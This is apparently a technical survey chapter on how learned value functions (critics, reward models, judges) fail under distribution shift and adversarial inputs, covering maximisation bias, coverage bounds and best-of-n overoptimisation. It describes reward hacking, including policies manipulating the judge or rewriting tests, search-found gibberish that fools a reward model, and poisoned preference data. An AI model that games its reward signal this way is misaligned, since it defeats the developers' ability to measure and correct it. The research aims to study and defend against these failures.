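# Robustness of Learned Value Functions to Distribution Shift and Adversarial Inputs

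## What a learned value function is and what can put it wrong

A learned value function is a model, trained on data, that scores how good a state, an action or an output is. Examples include a neural network that estimates the chance of winning from a given chess position and one, separate from a chatbot, that rates the chatbot's draft answers. Engineers build these functions because measuring quality directly is slow or expensive, as it requires playing the game to its end or having a person read the answer. The learned score substitutes for that measurement, and a computer can produce it millions of times a day.

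The score is reliable, at best, on inputs that resemble the model's training data. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the training data and the inputs the model receives later. An *out-of-distribution* input is one that is rare in the training data or absent from it, and an *adversarial* input is one that a person or an optimiser has chosen to make the score wrong. A value function is robust to the extent that its scores stay correct under these conditions.

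### Returns and critics

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent finds itself in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a number called the reward $r$, and lands in a new state $s'$. Its *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which it picks actions. Training aims at a high *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

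$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A value is an expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $\gamma = 0.99$, so a final reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts for 0.86. $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if it takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. A *critic* is a network that estimates either quantity.

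A critic need not wait for the end of an episode to learn. Bellman's equation says that the value of acting now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, and Q-learning, a standard algorithm, turns this into a training target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The algorithm then moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards $y$. For example, a robot might be in a hallway next to a charging room, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Entering the room uses energy, so $r = -1$. Inside, docking gives a reward of 10 and idling gives 2. Either action ends the episode, so the targets for these actions equal their rewards. Once the critic has learned these values, the target for entering is $-1 + 0.9 \times \max(10, 2) = 8$, which is the return from entering and then docking.

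Only the $-1$ in that target is measured, and the rest is the critic's own estimate. Suppose the robot has never tried idling and the network happens to output 20 for it. The maximum selects that 20, the only estimate not based on data, so the target for entering becomes 17. The error can then spread back to earlier states.

### Reward models, process reward models and judges

Games come with a reward; conversations do not. A *reward model* fills the gap by learning from comparisons. An annotator, human or AI, sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and marks one as chosen, $y_c$, and the other as rejected, $y_r$. The model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual loss from the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the probability of choosing one response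 over another depends only on the difference of their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \quad \Delta = r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r), \quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network until the average loss over the data is low.

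Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the loss, so a single score has no absolute meaning. This makes it harder to combine several reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) made different models' scores comparable by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. A more serious problem is that the loss has terms only for responses in the dataset, so the score of any other response depends on how the network extrapolates.

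A *process reward model* scores each step of reasoning. Its labels come at the step boundaries and are typically 1 for correct, 0 for neutral and −1 for incorrect. They apply to the step itself, which may be valid even if the path doesn't lead to a solution. Rating a whole solution requires combining the step scores, for instance by taking the mean, or the minimum if one bad step should invalidate the solution. The closely related *outcome reward model* learns from right and wrong final answers, without any pairs.

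A *judge* is a language model that grades another model's output, often without special training. Its prompt contains the instructions, the question and one or two answers, and it gives its verdict as text. The textbook reproduces an influential judge prompt from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, which includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. Setting the sampling temperature to 0 makes a judge's ratings more consistent, but they can still be consistently wrong. It is also hard to tell which inputs are out-of-distribution for a judge, because its training data include most of what its makers could collect, and few outsiders know what that was.

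| Kind | What it scores | What it learns from | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | A state, or an action in a state | Rewards the agent receives | Choosing actions; steadying policy training |
| Reward model | A whole response | Preference pairs | Selecting outputs; training a policy |
| Process reward model | Each reasoning step | Labels on steps | Guiding search; ranking solutions |
| Judge | One response, or two side by side | General training plus a prompt | Evaluation; labelling preferences; training a policy |

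These uses put different amounts of pressure on the score. A Q-learning agent takes whichever action has the highest $Q(s,a)$. A search procedure drops the branches of reasoning that score badly. *Best-of-n* sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes further and changes the policy itself, by maximising the average score minus a penalty:

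$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{sft}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ is the policy before this training, and the KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the new policy's distribution of responses has moved from it. In all four cases the procedure favours high scores, and a response can score high because it is good or because the function's estimate is too high. *Overoptimisation* is pushing the score so far that true quality stops rising or starts to fall. To detect it, a developer needs a *gold score*, a more trusted measure of quality to compare with the learned score.

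### How unfamiliar inputs arrive

A learned value function can go wrong when conditions change after training. A robot trained in summer may encounter snow, or users may ask a chatbot a kind of question that did not exist when annotators compared its answers. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink doctors had used to mark lesions they thought were cancerous. If a clinic uses the network to make the diagnosis, its images will not have been marked yet. Nobody chooses such changes to exploit the model's weaknesses, so a fresh labelled sample from the new conditions gives a fair estimate of how much worse the model performs.

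Distribution shift can also come from changes in the policy, even when the environment stays the same. A reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and the policy is then trained to raise the reward model's score, so its responses drift away from those the annotators saw. Eisenstein and colleagues describe the result as a "semi-adversarial dynamic". The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to regions of the output space that the evaluator's training data barely represent, where superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score. *Coverage* is how well the training data represent what the final policy will produce. This drift is harder to assess than a change in the environment because its direction depends on the score. Training pushes the policy towards errors that inflate the score and away from errors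 that deflate it, so the reward model can be accurate on average over ordinary responses while the policy moves towards the responses it overrates.

Attackers can also cause errors by choosing the input. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a leading public reward model gave random strings of tokens an average score of −3.42, compared with +17.48 for answers by GPT-5. Gibberish found by search averaged +43.78. The model correctly gave the random strings low scores, so testing it only on random odd inputs would not have revealed the problem.

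An attacker's options depend on their access to the function. Someone who has the weights can compute the gradient of the score with respect to the input and use it to find changes that raise the score. Anyone can do this to a reward model with public weights. Someone who can only query the function has to search by trying inputs and seeing their scores. Zhang and colleagues did this by using reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce the gibberish, with the target's scores as its only feedback.

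An ordinary RLHF policy gets the same feedback as the attack. The attack used a standard policy-training algorithm, but with the KL penalty switched off and a step that scrambled the model's sentences into nonsense. So even if a developer expects no outside attackers, the training run includes a query-only optimiser.

An attacker can also build a flaw into the value function by corrupting its training data, for example by adding or relabelling comparisons so that answers containing some phrase always win. Held-out pairs from the same source carry the same corruption, so accuracy on them can stay high.

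### Many functions fit the same data

A function can pass every check on held-out data and still fail on inputs of all these kinds, because many functions usually fit the data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline *underspecified* when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Suppose a reward model computes $a \times \text{quality} + b \times \text{length}$, and in every training pair the better answer exceeds the other by the same amount $d$ in both quality and length. The score difference is then $(a+b)d$, so every choice of $a$ and $b$ with $a + b = 1$ has the same loss on the training pairs and on held-out pairs of the same kind. But a long, empty answer with quality 0 and length 10 scores 0 if $a=1$ and $b=0$, and 10 if $a=0$ and $b=1$.

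The ink on the skin lesions is a different problem from underspecification, and D'Amour and colleagues distinguish the two. Doctors may have decided which lesions to mark using information that the image lacks, in which case the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use the ink, and every well-trained network would share the defect. Under underspecification, a sound function is among the candidates, but nothing in the training pipeline ensures that it is selected. Training runs that differ only in their random seed can then behave differently after deployment. This suggests a simple diagnostic of training several times with different seeds and checking where the results differ.

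Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining seeds with five finetuning seeds each. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds gave their top scores to different summaries, out of 16 candidates, more than half the time. When one model was used to rank outputs, models with a different pretraining seed also scored its top-ranked outputs markedly lower than it did. This is stronger evidence of a problem than the different top choices, which might be harmless if the top few candidates were about equally good. RLHF lowered the agreement between models further, most of all when the KL penalty was weak.

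*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) finds a similar scatter among reward models that had even less room to vary. Its ten models shared one frozen language model and one preference dataset, and only their small scoring layers were trained separately. The variance of their scores for the same response ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged above 4. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a response that leads another by 2 points has an 88% chance of being preferred. The free constant in the loss could explain some of this variance but not all of it, because the score differences between responses also varied substantially across models.

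### CoinRun: a critic that valued the wall

The best-known illustration comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen. The game can generate an unlimited number of levels. The character starts at the far left, and the coin, which is the only source of reward, is at the far right. Touching an obstacle on the way is fatal.

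Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, they moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. The reward function had been correct throughout. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour either goal. The paper calls this failure *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent stays capable in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

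Counting how often the agent gets the coin understates the problem, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) reran the experiment on 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a script that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain the difference.

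Slightly more varied coin placement during training helped a lot in this game. Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere. A maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner needed more variation. The agent kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

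The agent learned by an actor-critic method, in which a policy (the actor) and a critic estimating $V(s)$ train side by side. Langosco and colleagues averaged the critic's output over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The coin's lack of effect may not be an error, since $V(s)$ describes the return of the policy the agent actually follows, and a policy that runs past coins gains little from having one in view. But the high values at the end wall are wrong when there is no coin there, because an agent that stays at the end has almost no reward left to collect.

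The critic and the policy made different mistakes. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although in a typical episode the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. A developer therefore cannot identify a critic's errors from the agent's behaviour, or infer that a critic is sound because the agent does well. In this method the critic only helps train the policy, but a Q-learning agent acts directly on its learned values, so it would have headed for the wall and had no reason to leave.

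### Goodhart's law in four forms

The CoinRun agent failed when somebody moved the coin, but selecting for high scores can cause failures even when nobody changes the environment. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the *regressional* form, the score equals true quality plus noise, so picking the highest scores also selects for noise that raises the score. In the *extremal* form, very high scores occur only in conditions unlike those in which score and quality were correlated, and the correlation fails there. In the *causal* form, someone raises the score by changing a feature that is correlated with quality but does not cause it. In the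 *adversarial* form, another agent with its own goals exploits the fact that decisions depend on the score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example of the causal form. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Selecting answers by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. The paper reports that no adversarial effects were expected in its experiments, because the models were too weak for such strategies, and warns that its results might not carry over to stronger models. Four years later, Wang and colleagues list manipulating the judge and rewriting the tests among the typical patterns of reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward signal.

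The forms of error need different remedies. More accurate scores reduce regressional error but never remove it, since any inexact score contains some noise. Reducing extremal error requires data from the region that selection will reach, or a limit on how far selection goes.

### The order of work

The first step is to write down the threat: which inputs the function will receive, who or what chooses them, with what access, and how strongly the system will select on the score. D'Amour and colleagues similarly ask for a *contract*, an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test could prove false. The threat description should also name the gold score to be used for settling disputes.

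The next step is to test the function on inputs that match the threat, because held-out accuracy cannot distinguish between the candidate functions. If the only danger is a change in the world, a fixed set of shifted inputs may be enough. If a policy will train against the score, testing has to include training one and tracking the gold score. The results show what to strengthen, through new data, a different training method or a more cautious way of combining several models. The strengthened function then needs to be tested with new attacks, since it may have learned to resist only the old ones. Some weakness will remain, so limits on optimisation are needed to keep the policy away from it, along with monitoring in use to catch cases where the limits were too loose. Without test results, a team setting those limits can only guess how much optimisation the score can withstand.

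## How a small average error becomes a bad decision

Held-out error is an average over many inputs, but a decision depends on whichever input has the highest score. Suppose a language model answers one fixed prompt and a reward model scores its outputs from 0 to 10. The reward model correctly gives nearly all the outputs a 5, but it gives one worthless output a 10. The language model writes this output with probability 0.001, and it is just as rare in the reward model's training and test data. The average error is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, or 0.1% of the scale.

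A held-out test would probably miss the problem. A sample of 500 outputs omits the overrated one 61% of the time, and the measured error is then exactly zero. Pairwise accuracy barely drops either, because only about one pair in 500 includes that output. But a procedure that keeps the highest-scoring output will return this worthless one whenever it is among the candidates.

### The highest estimate is usually too high

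The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose several options are equally good, and each estimate equals the true value plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 for 3 options, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. This is *maximisation bias*, an instance of the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The bias grows slowly with normal noise, but heavier-tailed errors can make it grow much faster.

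*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the effect in decision analysis, where someone who picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. In a correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) gave revised figures for three options with unit-normal noise. The expected disappointment is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. Across the same three cases, the chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 92%.

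If the options are equal, the bias inflates the forecast but doesn't make the choice worse. The bias is more harmful when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose one option is worth exactly 1 and its estimate has no error, while ten others are worth 0 and their estimates have unit-normal noise. The highest of the ten noisy estimates exceeds 1 about 82% of the time, so choosing the highest estimate usually means picking a worthless option. Unfamiliar inputs are like the noisy options. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2021) explain in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* that a critic's errors can vary far more for actions that are rare in its data, and the maximum then tends to favour those actions.

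Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates by Bayesian methods before comparing them. If true values have mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and an estimate $\hat v$ has noise variance $\sigma^2$, the adjusted estimate in the simplest normal case is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}(\hat v - m)$$

Shrinking the estimates towards the mean corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged when every option has the same noise. When the noise differs, the least certain estimates shrink the most, which can change the choice. But a reward model that outputs a single number provides no $\sigma$, so its score of 10 for the worthless output looks as certain as its score of 5 for a common one.

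### How Q-learning compounds the bias

In Q-learning the maximum is part of the training target, so the bias enters the critic itself. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this case well before the optimiser's curse had its name. They assumed $n$ equally good actions whose estimates have independent errors spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The maximum then overshoots by an average of

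$$\epsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

and the update passes $\gamma$ times this amount back to the previous state. With five actions and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the overshoot is 0.2 before discounting. It is largest when many actions are about equally good, as in fine-grained navigation, and smallest when one action is clearly best. Thrun and Schwartz expected it to be a smaller problem in board games, where few moves are good.

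A small overestimate can disrupt a long plan because discounting leaves little difference between the values of neighbouring states. For a task with a goal worth 1, five actions and a path of 60 steps, Thrun and Schwartz predicted that Q-learning would fail in their worst-case scenario if $\epsilon$ exceeded 0.0094. They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal around an obstacle, using several kinds of function approximator. One kind often produced values more than 10 above their targets, although no return in the task could exceed 1.

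An agent that can act will correct some overestimates by trying the overrated action, receiving less reward than expected and lowering its estimate. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent cannot do this because it learns from a fixed dataset. Fakoor and colleagues describe a resulting cycle in which an inflated estimate for an unfamiliar action raises the targets for familiar ones, and the network's extrapolation from the raised values then inflates the unfamiliar estimates further. The hallway robot's estimate of 20 for the untried idling action began such a cycle by raising the value of entering the charging room.

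One response is to use separate estimates for choosing an action and for valuing it. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt) introduced this method and showed that it sometimes underestimates the maximum instead. The method works to the extent that the two estimates have independent errors. If two networks trained on the same data both overestimate the value of an unfamiliar action, one will select that action and the other will also assign it too high a value.

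### If the error is small everywhere

A guarantee is possible if the error is small for every state and action. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and suppose the critic's estimate $\hat Q$ is always within $\epsilon$ of it. In some state the best action is $a$, but the agent acts greedily and takes $b$, the action with the highest estimate. Then

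$$Q^*(s,b) \;\ge\; \hat Q(s,b) - \epsilon \;\ge\; \hat Q(s,a) - \epsilon \;\ge\; Q^*(s,a) - 2\epsilon$$

The outer inequalities use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because $b$ has the highest estimate. A single greedy choice followed by optimal behaviour therefore costs at most $2\epsilon$. The agent goes on choosing greedily, though, so it can lose as much again at the next step, discounted by $\gamma$. If $L$ is the largest total loss from any state, then $L \le 2\epsilon + \gamma L$, and so

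$$L \le \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee built on an earlier result by Bertsekas to prove a limit on how much return an agent can lose by acting greedily on an approximate value function. The limit is $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the function's largest error at any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss can be about 200 times that error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns cannot exceed 100, and an error of 0.1 could reduce the return by about 20.

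Losses this large can occur even with a single state and two actions. Suppose one action gives a reward of $2\epsilon$, the other gives none, and both lead back to the same state. The optimal values of the two actions then differ by $2\epsilon$. If the critic underestimates the rewarded action by $\epsilon$ and overestimates the other by $\epsilon$, the estimates tie. An agent that always breaks the tie by choosing the unrewarded action loses $2\epsilon$ at every step.

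When a reward model scores a whole response, there is only one decision, so the bound is $2\epsilon$. The overrated output makes $\epsilon = 10$, which gives a bound of 20 on a scale that ends at 10. Substituting the average error of 0.01 would give 0.02, but the theorem holds only for the maximum error, and the actual loss from returning the overrated output is 5.

A developer also cannot measure $\epsilon$ directly, because that would require knowing $Q^*$. Singh and Yee suggest bounding it by $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\delta$ is the largest change that one more exact Bellman update would make to the estimates. But $\delta$ is still a maximum over all states, including those absent from the data. And the theorem does not show that training will make the error small.

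An agent can lose very little return and still fail the task completely. If $\gamma = 0.5$ and a reward of 1 is 15 steps away, that reward is worth only 0.00003 now, so an agent that never reaches it loses almost no discounted return. Singh and Yee therefore advise care in choosing the discount factor and the size of the rewards. The bound also concerns error relative to the optimal values $Q^*$, and a critic that perfectly predicts the returns of a poor policy may still be far from those values.

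### From everywhere to on average

Held-out data give an estimate of the average error under the distribution they came from, here written $\mu$. The *coverage coefficient* $C$ relates this to the average error under a policy $\pi$. It is the largest ratio between the probability the policy gives an output and the probability the data give it:

$$C = \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

If $e(y)$ is the size of the error on output $y$, then

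$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e(y) \;\le\; C\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[e]$$

A policy that always gives the overrated output has $C = 1/0.001 = 1{,}000$. The bound on its average error is $1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10$, which equals its actual error. If the policy gave an output that could never appear in the data, $C$ would be infinite and the held-out average would place no limit on the policy's error.

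The ratio can become enormous for text. If each token of a 500-token response is 2% more probable under the new policy than under the old one, the whole response is about 20,000 times more probable. For a critic, the ratio compares how often the policy and the data reach a state and take an action there. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the largest such ratio over all states, actions and steps of an episode. A policy that reaches rare states can therefore have poor coverage, even if its actions in each state are common.

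It also matters which policies the data cover. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts assuming that the data cover a single policy, usually the optimal one, with the much stronger assumption that they cover all policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a result by Rashidinejad and colleagues that single-policy coverage is enough for offline learning, and that the number of samples required is proportional to $C$. If $C$ is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data.

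Greedy selection can fail even when the data cover the best policy. In the example, the best policy avoids the overrated output and otherwise behaves like the language model, so its $C$ is 1.001, nearly as low as possible. Picking the highest score still fails. The positive results rely on *pessimism*, which lowers estimates where data are scarce. Greedy selection needs good coverage of every policy that an error might lead it to choose.

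$C$ can also overstate the danger, because it ignores how the value function generalises. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) uses a ratio of errors instead of a ratio of probabilities. It divides a critic's mean squared Bellman error under the policy by the same error under the data, and takes the largest value that any function in the model class could produce. Bellman error is the mismatch between the critic's estimates and their training targets. If a network could overrate the rare output only by also misjudging common ones, held-out tests would reveal the problem and this ratio would be small. Large neural networks are flexible enough that a developer shouldn't assume their errors are linked in this way.

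For critics, a finite $C$ may not be enough. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows that estimating a policy's value can require an impractical number of samples even when $C$ is bounded and the model class contains the true value function. The inequality above concerns the error of a trained function and does not bound how much data a critic needs to make that error small.

### What selection does to the rare output

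Best-of-$n$ selects the overrated output if it appears at least once among the $n$ samples. The probability of this is $1 - 0.999^n$, which is 9.5% for best-of-100 and 63% for best-of-1,000. Selecting the overrated output raises the score but lowers the true quality.

| Procedure | Chance of returning the overrated output | Average score | Average true quality | KL divergence from the language model, in nats |
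|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One sample | 0.1% | 5.005 | 4.995 | 0 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.0% | 5.05 | 4.95 | 0.01 |
| Best-of-100 | 9.5% | 5.48 | 4.52 | 0.34 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | 8.16 | 1.84 | 3.7 |
| Always the overrated output | 100% | 10 | 0 | 6.9 |

Best-of-$n$ can make an output at most $n$ times as probable as before, so $C$ is at most $n$ and the average error is at most $n$ times the original average. For best-of-100, the average error is 0.95, just under the limit of 1.

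In this example selection can only do harm, because the ordinary outputs are all equally good. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a case where selection can also help. It has five possible outputs, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%. Their true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and their scores are 0, 0.45, 0.8, 0.92 and 1. The scores are nearly right for the three common outputs and far too high for the two rare ones. Average true quality starts at 0.31, rises to 0.68 at best-of-8 and falls to 0.29 at best-of-100, because the top-scoring output is mostly the good third one in small samples and one of the two overrated ones in large samples. When Wahi instead gave the most common output a score of 0.9, although it was worth nothing, quality fell from the start, but ordinary held-out data would easily expose that error.

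Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove general results of this kind in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They measure a reward model's mean squared error, $\varepsilon^2$, over the responses that the original language model writes to a given prompt. Their bound on how far best-of-$n$ falls short of a good comparison policy has two terms. One shrinks as $n$ grows, because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The other grows like $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, because more samples also turn up more of the reward model's rare errors. For some problems, the actual loss grows at about that rate. Huang and colleagues warn that developers may be unable to tell the $n$ at which more sampling starts to do harm, especially for an individual prompt.

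Neither a well-chosen $n$ nor a better selection method can remove the difficulty entirely. Suppose a selector sees only the scores and probabilities in the example. Rejecting the rare output loses 5 points of quality if its score of 10 is correct, and returning it loses 5 points if it is worthless. A selector that returns it with probability $p$ loses $5(1-p)$ on average in the first case and $5p$ in the second, so in the worse case it loses at least 2.5.

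Huang and colleagues' general lower bound is $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ is the average, not maximum, probability ratio under the good policy. The theorem applies when $C$ is at least 16. For a policy that always gives the rare output, the average and maximum ratios are both 1,000. The mean squared error is $0.001 \times 10^2 = 0.1$, so the bound is also 2.5. By the theorem, at least one problem with these values of $C$ and $\varepsilon^2$ is this hard, but many are easier. To apply any of these bounds, a developer also needs the error measured on responses from the language model in use, not from another model.

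KL divergence is a poor guide to the harm done by a rare error. Moving all the probability to the overrated output gives a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.001) = 6.9$ nats, which a penalty might prevent. But best-of-100 moves the distribution by only 0.34 nats and returns a worthless answer almost one time in ten. Wahi bounds the added error by $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where $M$ is the width of the range of errors. For best-of-100 the bound is about 4.1, but the actual increase is 0.94. For the policy that always gives the overrated output, the bound is 18.6, which is more than the largest possible error.

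The direction in which a policy moves matters as much as the distance. Wahi compares two policies that start from three equally likely outputs, one of them overrated. The first policy moves 0.280 nats and makes the overrated output less likely. The second moves only 0.013 nats but has the larger error, because it makes the overrated output more likely.

### When a perfect ranking trains a worse policy

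A reward model that makes no ranking errors may still work well for one use and badly for another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of output pairs that the model ranks in the same order as true quality. A model that ranks every possible pair correctly is optimal for best-of-$n$, because its top-scoring candidate is truly the best in the sample, whether that candidate leads by 10 points or by 0.001.

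Policy training depends on how far apart the scores are, as well as on their order. Suppose a policy gives one output probability $p$ and another $1-p$, with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, and training adjusts the log-odds between them. The gradient of the average score with respect to the log-odds is $p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$. At $p = 0.5$, scores of 1 and 0 give a gradient of 0.25, and scores of 0.51 and 0.50 give 0.0025. Both pairs rank the outputs identically, but with the closer scores the policy initially shifts toward the higher-scoring output a hundred times more slowly.

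Razin and colleagues measure this with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the outputs the policy currently writes. They prove that the time needed to raise either the average score or true quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients, vanishingly small training steps and a policy that chooses tokens through a softmax, which turns the network's outputs into probabilities. The constant of proportionality depends on the response length and on how sensitive the network is to its parameters, so the theorem doesn't predict a number of training steps.

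Another theorem applies to *tabular* policies, which have a separate parameter for each possible output. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes true quality rise arbitrarily slowly during training, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it rise fast. The accurate model gives nearly equal scores to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce. The inaccurate model scores one good output far above everything else and ranks the rest wrongly. Fast improvement requires a small KL penalty, and it takes longer the less often the starting policy produces the good output. The theorem shows only that such reward models exist, and Razin and colleagues stress that high accuracy does not make a reward model bad for training.

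The variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. A reward model that gives clearly different scores to a weak policy's outputs may give nearly equal scores to all of a stronger policy's outputs. Razin and colleagues prove, again for tabular policies, that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy, so a ranking of reward models that ignores the policy they will train can be misleading.

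Their experiments used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and a strong reward model as the gold score. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from a public dataset. A sixth kept the gold score's ranking, and so had 100% accuracy, but compressed the differences between outputs. With all scores on a common scale, the compressed model's variance was 0.111, while the other five ranged from 0.314 to 0.630. The gold score rose significantly more slowly when the policy was trained on the compressed model than on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself.

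After one epoch, the increase in the gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly than either, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, including one built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy is not a general result. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship changes with the set of reward models.

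Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the imperfect reward models, the gold score levelled off sooner and could fall. Reward models that were accurate on the public dataset but not on the policy's own outputs worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking. The model trained only on public data ranked 76% of public pairs correctly but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. Increasing the variance of its scores would not fix this lack of coverage of the policy's outputs. Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance, but it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples, and it did not change the trends in preliminary experiments.

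Low variance can also delay the damage from a rare error. In the original example, if a tabular policy trains with exact gradients and no KL penalty, the gradient on the overrated output's parameter is the output's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. At the start this is about $0.001 \times 5 = 0.005$. Once the output's probability reaches 0.5, the gradient is $0.5 \times 2.5 = 1.25$, which is 250 times larger. True quality can therefore stay almost level for a long time and then collapse, and a short trial run may end before the collapse begins.

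## Testing on fixed sets of shifted inputs

The easiest way to look for errors that ordinary held-out data miss is to collect unusual inputs in advance and run the value function on them. This requires no policy training or search, so a developer can repeat it on every new version of the function.

### Building the set

The threat description determines which shifts to include. A reward model for a customer-service chatbot might need categories for misspelt questions, translated answers, and confident answers that omit a necessary warning. Each category needs pairs of responses for which the developer knows which response is better. The developer can take a pair with a trusted label and edit both responses in a way that shouldn't change their order, such as adding spaces around the punctuation, or damage a good response in one specific way and pair it with the original. For some tasks, a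 program can also check which responses are correct. For a process reward model, the developer can build pairs of steps in the same way.

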